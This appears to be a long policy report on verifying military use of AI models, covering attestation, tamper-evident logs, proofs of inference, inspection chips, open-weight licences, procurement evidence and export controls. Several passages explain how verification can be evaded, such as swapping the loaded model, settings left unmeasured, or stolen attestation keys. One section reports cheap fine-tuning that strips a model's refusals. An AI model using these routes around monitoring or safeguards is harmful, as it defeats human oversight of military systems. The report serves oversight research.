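A reviewer who samples a live system's logs has to take the server operator's word that the logs are complete and that the approved model wrote the answers in them. Several technical tools can replace part of that trust with evidence. They range from a simple hash, which takes almost no computing, to a mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer, which takes roughly 40 to 90 times as much computing as running the model.

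### Hashes and signed files

The widely used SHA-256 method computes a 64-character hash from any file, and changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of an approved model, and a contractor can check it against the hash of the copy on a classified server, even if the server has no connection to the developer.

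An attacker who could replace both the model and the published hash would defeat this check. Developers guard against that by signing the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA has signed the models in its catalogue this way since 2025.

The hash has to cover everything that shapes the model's behaviour. An integrator could leave the original weights untouched but load a small extra file of fine-tuned weights beside them, rewrite the standing instructions or switch off a filter. A legitimate change can also cause a mismatch. If a contractor compresses the weights to fit a smaller server, the hash changes completely, and only new tests can show whether the compressed model still recognises an ambulance.

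A more serious weakness is that a hash identifies a file on a disk but doesn't show which model the server ran. A contractor could hash the approved file and then load another. An intruder could also tamper with the machine running the model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes work by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium on how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security controls detecting it. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has a financial interest in the result.

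### Attestation

Attestation connects the hash to a running machine. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. An attestation check has four steps.

1. As the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before launching it, from the lowest-level firmware up to the serving program, the weights and the filter.
2. The chip combines each hash with a running measurement: new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the new component). Software that starts later can add to the measurement but cannot erase what came before.
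3. A checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the measurement. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old reply.
4. The checker verifies the signature with the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with an approved value.

Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, so even the server's administrator cannot read it. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a guide from the vendor Confidential AI, explains how a key server can give secrets only to machines that attest that they are running approved software.

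A developer could use this method to enforce a limit by delivering encrypted weights and having a key server release the key only to machines running the approved filter. The Pentagon would probably object if the developer ran the key server, because withholding a key would work much like a kill switch. If the Pentagon ran the server, it could change the rule and release the key to a machine without the filter.

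Companies already sell confidential computing for language models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that the Canadian developer Cohere uses it to keep customers' data hidden from itself and the cloud provider. Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves the model, so independent auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data.

A measurement is useful only if auditors have examined the software that the approved value identifies. If the serving program reads "filter on" or "filter off" from a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover, the chip will sign the same value either way.

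### Logs that expose tampering

On a classified network, the military and its contractors hold the logs and could edit them. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing or deleting entry 500 breaks the link to entry 501. The operator could still rebuild the chain from entry 500 onwards, so an inspector needs to receive the latest hash regularly, perhaps every night. A rebuilt chain would then not match a hash the inspector already holds.

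When the hashes are arranged as a tree, checking a single entry takes little computation. In a log of a million entries, the operator can prove that one is present by showing about 20 hashes, without revealing the other entries. Web browsers have relied on public logs of this kind for years to catch fraudulent website certificates.

A chained log protects only the entries written to it, so it can't reveal a request that the operator never recorded. Attestation can help if the approved program writes a numbered entry before it releases each answer, because a gap in the numbering then shows that an entry is missing. This method doesn't detect requests sent to a different server.

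### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

A verifier can use a cryptographic proof to establish which model produced an answer, without relying on a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights like a hash. When the model answers a request, the provider computes a proof that running those weights on that request gives that answer. The verifier can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier also learns nothing about the hidden inputs except that the statement being proved is true.

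An ordinary language model's computations are hard to prove because they use rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. Most proof systems therefore use a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) found that this version of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the ordinary version at 86.3 percent of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. A military buyer would have to run its own tests on the whole-number version, because soldiers would use that version.

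The computation needed to prove a model's run has fallen quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a faster method for models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) put its overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions checking compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development as one possible use.

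Two other recent systems make different compromises. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves random samples of the calculation so the provider can keep serving the ordinary model. The start-up Attestable announced its system in August, but *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a commentary by the company noze, found nothing public that outsiders could re-run.

| System | Model | Reported cost | Main restriction | Figures from |
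|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times the model's own computing time | Leaks information about weights and prompts to the verifier | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip; 71 to 93 times the time needed to read the prompt | By default, each proof checks only one token of the answer | Solberg and Song |
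| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters in its main test | 450 seconds of chip time per proof | Accepts some wrong computation | Song |
| Attestable | 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second on one H100 | Early company figures | noze |

An inspector can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If a command sends a million requests of 4,096 tokens a day, proving every answer at Sable's price would cost about $64,000 a day, and proving a random 1 percent would cost $640. If an unapproved model had produced 500 of the million answers, the sample would have a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it had produced only ten, the chance would be about 10 percent. The command would have to commit to all its answers before the inspector chose the sample, or it could arrange for the sample to contain only answers from the approved model.

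Checking only part of each calculation takes much less computation still. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to every step of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a few steps to check. The resulting file is about 3.4 megabytes and contains some of the model's weights. A small change outside the revealed steps could escape the check.

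These systems are mostly designed to catch a provider that cheats to save money, for instance by substituting a smaller model. A military unit that wanted a forbidden answer might instead change only a word or two. At Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of an answer's tokens and still pass. That is tolerable for catching a substituted model, but changing one word in a targeting answer, from "school" to "depot", could kill people. Sable checks every token, so it would catch that change.

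Song also points out that the proof shows the provider has a valid calculation, regardless of which chip performed it. A provider could run the calculation again later to make the proof. This would save it no money, but a unit hiding a forbidden use wouldn't care about the expense. The unit could get its real answer from another model, then prove that the approved model had answered a harmless request.

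### A worked example

An army headquarters uses a model with a filter that blocks requests to track the country's own citizens. A ministry inspector wants evidence that the filter was on, but has no clearance to read the requests. Attestation and a tamper-evident log could provide that evidence.

1. The inspector and the developer examine the serving program, the weights, the filter and the settings, and agree on an approved measurement. The program has no option to answer without running the filter.
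2. When the server starts, the program creates a signing key in protected memory. The chip attests to the measurement and the matching public key together, so the inspector knows that anything signed with that key came from the approved program.
3. An analyst asks which roads to a port can carry heavy lorries. The program runs the filter, then the model, and signs a receipt. The receipt contains the number 48,213, the filter's version, the hash of the previous receipt, and hashes of the request and the answer.
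4. That night the headquarters sends the day's receipts to the inspector, who checks the signatures and looks for missing numbers.

The program has to add a secret random number to the request before hashing it. Otherwise the inspector could guess likely requests, hash each guess and look for a match. In a dispute, the headquarters could show the request and its random number to a judge with the right clearance, who could recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the one on the receipt.

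The inspector now has good evidence that the approved model answered request 48,213 with its filter on. The evidence does not show that the filter judged the request correctly or that the headquarters had no second server.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the attestation, so the inspector would not have to trust the chip, but the available systems would need changes first. Song's design hides the provider's weights and standing instructions from a customer who knows the request, whereas the army wants to hide the request from the inspector. The first version of the design also does not cover separate filter models, so the army would need a second proof for the filter, linked to the same request.

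### Chips built for inspection

Ordinary attestation covers whatever the chip maker chose to measure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which a British government research agency commissioned, proposes a more general device. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through a second processor, which would inspect it. This processor would also sign receipts for what the chip did and combine them into short statements, such as "this chip ran only approved models in May". A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both processors and wipe the signing key if anyone broke in.

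The processor could also enforce rules. A state might allow a powerful model to run only on listed devices with certain safeguards, which would help it show other states that it was not secretly using its civilian AI in weapons. The companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggests that a military data centre could stay cut off from outside networks and release only statements of compliance.

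The most ambitious military use is in weapons, where a drone's chip might sign a statement that the drone's software requires an operator to approve each target. An inspector checking the drone hunting armoured vehicles in a valley would also need to know that the chip controlled the weapon, that no second computer could bypass it, and that the crew could not fit an unrestricted chip when war began. The researchers who propose the device call this last problem "very difficult". They also ask how foreign inspectors could check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

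Even with the right chip installed, a state could stop sharing the chip's reports at any time if reporting were all the chip did. A rule that the chip enforced would be harder to abandon, but someone would first have to translate a promise such as "a human in the loop" into a condition a processor can check. A chip may not even be able to detect that it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

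### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines technical tools with older arms control methods. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a state would have to defeat several of them to hide a violation.

| Layer | How it would work | Special hardware? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they run for confidential analysis | Yes | Suppliers that some states don't trust |
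| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Yes | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Yes | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | No | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
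| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | No | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and hacking reveal hidden activity | No | Other states may not be able to check the findings |

States could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with relatively little preparation. These methods can also reveal a second server in the headquarters, which would not appear in the first server's receipts. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the three hardware layers without substantial further research.

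The scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so it could apply to training a large military model. A drone or a single classified server that recommends targets would fall far below that scale. Inspectors would have to adapt the methods for these smaller systems, and there might be only a few potential whistleblowers.

The tools differ greatly in readiness:

- **In use:** companies already rely on hashes, signatures, attestation and tamper-evident logs, though mostly for commercial security.
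- **Prototypes:** researchers have built cryptographic proofs for large models. They have also used confidential computing to test a model while hiding the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer, which would suit a military with secret test questions.
- **Proposals:** the inspection processor for AI chips, its use in drones and the full six-layer scheme exist only on paper.

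### What happens to the answer

None of the technical tools can show what people do with a model's output. If a model ranked vehicles, the receipt and the text that OpenAI's classifiers process would be the same whether the ranking went to an officer or straight to a drone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives a similar example from computer security, in which a chip that searches software for weaknesses cannot determine whether its user intends to repair or exploit them.

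For the promise "our model is not used in fully autonomous weapons", technical proof can therefore settle which model ran on a particular machine and help establish where the machine was. A device can estimate its distance from a trusted landmark by timing signals between them, usually precisely enough to identify the country. This would be some evidence for a promise such as OpenAI's that its models run only in the cloud, although a data centre and a drone could be in the same country. A cryptographic proof alone would not help establish location, because it does not identify the chip.

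Proof of which model ran, and under what settings, does not establish whether a person selected the target. A tamper-evident log could include the operator's clicks and their timing, so that nobody could change those records undetected after a bad strike.

### Objections over secrecy, tampering and chip makers

Armed forces worry that inspection will reveal their operations. Even receipts with no readable requests show when a headquarters is busy, and a surge at three in the morning might warn an enemy of an attack. The headquarters could report only a daily statement that all requests complied, which would hide the timing but give the inspector less to examine. This compromise seems workable for an inspector from the same government. Foreign inspection is harder, because any device a state admits to a classified network might also be a spying tool.

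The developer may also want to keep a model's weights secret. About 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal them, so Solberg recommends Sable only for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, so it would suit a closed model better.

Physical tampering is a stronger objection to attestation, because a military usually controls the building that houses the server. According to noze, NVIDIA's stated security goals for its H100 chip do not include protection against sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. On Intel machines it stole attestation keys, which can be used to sign false measurements. On AMD machines it stole keys belonging to protected programs, but not the attestation key.

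Supporters of hardware guarantees reply that tamper-proof enclosures, cameras and surprise inspections would make such attacks much harder. That is plausible in a data centre but much less so in a drone that its crew has to repair. A cryptographic proof avoids the problem because a stolen chip key does not help anyone forge it. For a domestic contract, ordinary attestation may be good enough if the cloud company holds the servers and the unit under inspection has no physical access to them.

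Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker, because every signature depends on its keys and firmware. The Pentagon may trust NVIDIA, but China has obvious reasons not to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests open designs that rival states review together, or two inspection processors, one from each bloc, that lock the device if their outputs disagree. The extra processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the AI chip's cost to 10 percent.

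Rival states could also watch the factories and take apart randomly chosen chips. If they examined one chip in every thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips. If only one chip were sabotaged, they would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, and one may be enough to copy a protected model and run it without its safeguards.

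## Open-weight models and the enforcement of use restrictions

A state that wanted to run a protected model without its safeguards would have to bypass a chip's protections or steal the weights. But once a developer releases a model as open-weight, any limits it set on military use depend on the licence, whatever behaviour the model retains from training, and the law.

### What a developer gives up

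Suppose a developer learns that its model mistakes ambulances for military lorries at night. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can check who sends night-time images, warn them, install a corrected version and close the account of anyone who misuses the model. If it has already published the weights, it can only upload a corrected version and hope people notice. An army that downloaded the first version can keep using it for years, and the developer may not know the army has it.

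*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall weights after their release. People also make modified versions of released models. Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 100,000 of these derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went.

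Anthropic also could not see how Claude was used on classified networks. Unlike an open-weight developer, however, it knew which customer had the model and had a contract with that customer, which depended on Anthropic for the next version.

Some users still cannot run the largest open-weight models because of their size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than seventeen NVIDIA H100 chips can hold in memory. A senior engineer at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run such models on a threatening scale. A large army can get the necessary hardware but cannot fit it into a small drone.

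An army that a closed developer turns away has a good alternative in open-weight models such as Moonshot's K3. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Moonshot's own benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then about five weeks old.

### What the licences allow

Most open-weight developers use ordinary software licences, which do not restrict what the model is used for. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, rejects any licence that forbids a field of use. A developer that bans military use therefore cannot call its model open source under that definition.

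| Licence | Models | Military use | Courts named |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | No limit | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Most Qwen models; OpenAI's gpt-oss | No limit | None |
| AGPL-3.0 | Recent YOLO vision models from the company Ultralytics | No limit, but users who pass the software on must share their source code | None |
| Llama Community License | Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Banned, with exceptions that Meta has announced | California |
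| DeepSeek's own licence of October 2023 | DeepSeek-V3 as first released | Banned "in any way" | Hangzhou, China |

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under terms that banned military use, then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which has no such ban. The change probably made little difference to the Chinese armed forces, because to enforce the old terms against them, DeepSeek would have had to ask a court in its home city to rule against its own country's army.

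OpenAI's red lines are terms of its agreement with the Pentagon, so they do not apply to gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Users of gpt-oss agree only to the Apache licence and a short policy that requires them to obey the law. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that some newer Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Those terms protect the developer's revenue and would not stop an army from using the model.

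Meta's policy for Llama bans "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. In November 2024 Meta said that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama anyway, and it extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. The standard policy kept the ban, so a reader also has to check Meta's announcements to learn who may use Llama and for what. It is unclear whether the exception covers the army of Poland, a NATO member, because Meta named NATO but not Poland.

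### Suing an army

If a unit of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) fine-tuned Llama to plan electronic attacks, only Meta could sue for breach of the licence, because people harmed by the attacks have no contract with the unit. Under the licence, disputes go to Californian courts, where the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally protects foreign states and their armed forces from lawsuits.

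Meta could try two exceptions in the Act. One covers commercial activity, and the US Supreme Court wrote in 1992 that even a contract to buy army boots or bullets is commercial, because private companies make such contracts too. But the activity must also have a link to the United States, and fine-tuning a model on a server in Beijing has very little connection to the country. The other exception covers states that waive their immunity. Meta could argue that the unit waived China's immunity by accepting a licence with a California clause, but it would have to show that someone with authority to bind the Chinese state had accepted it. The unit might not have accepted the licence at all if it downloaded a copy that a third party had uploaded.

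Even if Meta won a lawsuit against a foreign army for breaching Llama's licence, Meta would gain little and the army would lose almost nothing. Meta gives Llama away, so it would struggle to prove a financial loss. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them, and US copyright law generally does not cover copying abroad. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act also stops creditors from seizing a foreign state's military property. Meta could end the army's licence and demand that it delete the files, but a Californian court could not check that it had.

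The licence is more effective against companies than against governments. A private contractor has no sovereign immunity, and one with customers or bank accounts in the United States could lose business or money by breaching the licence. Meta's ban probably restrains an American integrator that wants to sell a Llama-based tool to an unlisted government more than it restrains the PLA.

Under an MIT or Apache licence, the developer would have no case at all, because military use breaks no term.

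### Evidence of military use

In the best-known early case, six Chinese researchers published a paper in June 2024 describing ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions that they had built on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. They came from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Reuters reported on the paper that November, along with a second paper in which researchers linked to a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to work on electronic warfare. Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its policy. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced the exception for US agencies.

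The ChatBIT paper is strong evidence that military researchers built on Llama, because they had no obvious reason to falsely claim that they had used an American model. It provides little evidence that the tool worked well, because the researchers tested it themselves and had fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogues. No public evidence shows that a military unit used it.

By 2025 PLA units were asking for Chinese models, and most of the evidence comes from procurement notices. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. The platform that carried these documents posts about 25,000 notices a day.

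McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites notices requesting a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles, another to translate documents and analyse flight paths, and a third for "psychological attack" and propaganda. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the House committees also found an October 2024 notice for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network and a January 2026 notice for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system.

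A tender is good evidence that a unit wanted something. A contract award is better evidence, because a supplier has promised to deliver. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the DeepSeek contracts. Neither a tender nor a contract shows that the system worked or that soldiers used it. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

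Counting notices can also mislead. McFaul and Bresnick quote a March 2025 notice for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and the House committees quote the same two phrases from a notice dated July 10. The notices could be for two projects or the same one, or one office could have copied another's wording.

According to Cheung and Lau, a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who worked on PLA fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. This is the most direct evidence of use, but he was describing aeronautical research, so it supports use in weapons design and not in combat. The committees' finding about Zhipu is much weaker. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters, but had only "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company.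 They did not say what the visitors had discussed.

One notice may involve Llama, although it names only models from Chinese developers. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1. If the laboratory meant that model, its plan fell under Meta's military ban.

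Small vision models are more useful in weapons than large chatbots because they fit on a drone. The best-known family is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", which finds and labels objects in an image in one pass. Its creator, Joseph Redmon, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. His decision had no effect on the copies already in circulation, and other people have since developed newer versions.

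The evidence on which models drones run is mixed. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that Ukrainian developers adapt publicly available models with data from the front. That is good evidence of a common practice, but it does not identify the model in any particular drone. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence published an inventory of a Russian V2U drone, which it said could search for and choose targets by itself. The drone's computer used an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module. The inventory comes from one side in the war, but others with captured drones can check it. It is much better evidence about the chip than about the software, because a parts list does not show which vision model is installed. To identify the model, an examiner would have to extract the weights from the drone's memory, and the manufacturer may have encrypted them.

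### How long trained-in safeguards last

Researchers have repeatedly found that people who hold a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals, so a developer cannot rely on refusals to restrain users who ignore the licence.

In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests and did about as well as before on tests of general ability. The next year Dmitrii Volkov removed the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 30 minutes on one chip. Newer models are much larger, but the cost remains small for a state. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

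Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, though deliberate tampering had a larger effect. A contractor that fine-tunes a model on maintenance manuals may therefore remove some of the refusals its customer was counting on.

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each of which slightly adjusts the model's weights. Later that year Qi and colleagues tested this defence and found that modest changes to the fine-tuning set-up, sometimes only a different random starting point, could defeat it. Testing safeguards against one attack therefore gives a developer little evidence that they will withstand another.

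The best published result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of that material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training and did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt.

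Filtering training data would not enforce most limits on military use. A developer can leave out specialist virology and still have a useful product, but an army mainly wants a model to translate, summarise, write code and recognise vehicles, which civilian customers also want. A contractor would add the missing military knowledge by fine-tuning.

### Tracing a model's descendants

To enforce its Llama licence, Meta would first have to show that the suspect system was built from the model. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this, which compare the weights or the outputs of two models. Comparing hashes of the weights would not help, because fine-tuning changes the hash completely.

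Tests on weights rely on the random numbers that training starts from. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with differently arranged weights, even if developers train them on the same text. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so the fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's arrangement. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone could rearrange a model's weights to hide its origin, so they also built a test that still works after such changes. This test could also identify which parts of a small Llama model Meta had taken from a larger one, but it does not give an exact probability of a false match.

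Tests on outputs are less accurate but do not need the model file. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Ivica Nikolić and colleagues (2025) gave models the same prompts and checked whether two of them agreed more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it identified as descendants were correct matches. That error rate is acceptable for deciding whom to investigate but too high for imposing a penalty without more evidence. The tested models were also much smaller than those that armies now request.

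An unusual ability is sometimes enough to identify the model that another was copied from. In 2024 three developers, two of them students at Stanford, released a model called Llama3-V. A Chinese team noticed that it could read ancient characters on bamboo strips and made the same mistakes as the team's own model, which the team had trained on strips it scanned and labelled itself. Two of the Llama3-V developers apologised and withdrew the model.

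The Chinese team could do this because anyone could download Llama3-V. Testing weights requires a copy of the suspect file, and testing outputs requires permission to send the system thousands of prompts. A PLA laboratory will not give Meta either. Outsiders know that ChatBIT was built from Llama because its developers disclosed it. Capturing a drone could provide a copy of the weights, and an inspector working for an allied government might get access under a contract. In most other cases, the tests are useful only for systems that someone has released or leaked.

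Tests on weights also miss models that learned from another model's answers, a practice called distillation. The new model can start from its own random numbers, so its weights need not resemble the original's. Militaries already use the method, at least in research. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models private.

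### Export controls on weights

A US Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang concluded in August 2026 that the US government had no legal tool for controlling weights. That conclusion is too broad if it includes closed models, as events in June had shown.

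On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models worldwide. Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic has since made a newer Fable model generally available.

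Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful, because a person who chats with a model never receives its weights. It considers access to the weights a much clearer case of releasing technology. A company that sent closed weights to a foreign army could therefore be in serious legal trouble, while a company that published the same weights might not be, since export rules exclude software that is already widely available.

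American law separately restricts citizens from supporting military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia and some other countries. An American engineer who fine-tuned a public model for one of these agencies could break the law even if the developer published the model lawfully.

Other American measures affect weights only indirectly. Zhipu is on the Entity List, which limits what companies may send it but does not stop anyone from downloading its models. On November 15 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, including those in third countries. The announcement (BIS, 2026) does not mention weights, but the rule could make it harder for a foreign army to rent enough computing power to run a very large open model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the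 Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints, of which chips are the most obvious.

Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models, while NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. A licensing rule for American model weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

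China has proposed its own controls. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), a notice dated October 16, would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. It excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the recipient, destination and intended use of each covered technology. This requirement suits a sale to one customer, but a company that publishes weights for anyone to download has no single recipient to name.

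A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that open-source releases of restricted technology would get near-automatic licences under the draft export rules. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, the spokesperson said, but serving the same model over the internet would not. Later that month, Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, cited an account linked to the state broadcaster in reporting that DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad. The public comment period ended on November 15. If the final rules follow the draft, a foreign army would need China's permission to have a restricted closed model installed, but could still download an open one.

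### Release or restriction

Supporters of open release argue that American restrictions would not keep open models from anyone. An article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. Most governments and universities cannot afford to train a leading model, so they will build on whichever weights they can get. Another Just Security article objects that export controls would force developers to check each user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that open models help spread defensive tools.

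Publishing the weights also makes some developer assurances easier to check. Outsiders cannot run their own tests on Claude Gov, but anyone with enough computing power can run millions of tests on gpt-oss, compare its hash with the published one and publish the results. A government that holds the weights also need not worry that the supplier will disable the model remotely. Cheung and Wang cite this independence as a reason open weights suit China's security priorities, since military users can run and fine-tune models offline on classified data.

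One argument for restricting open-weight models is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean financial institutions. If the attacker had used a closed model, its developer could at least have shut down the attacker's account.

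Few participants in the debate want a complete ban. Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing models onto the American market only after they pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, favour better technical safeguards and new standards.

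The case for restricting the release of weights is weaker for military use than for cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a test before release shows that a model helps to make a pathogen, the developer can withhold the model or retrain it. Such a test cannot show which army will later use an ordinary translation or vision model, or for what purpose. Keeping the weights closed would let a developer choose its direct customers, but the PLA already has capable Chinese models, and Chinese military researchers have learned from the answers of closed American models. Restriction would help most when a new model is clearly better at a military task than any open model and the developer has not yet released its weights.

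## Certifying military systems built on open-weight models

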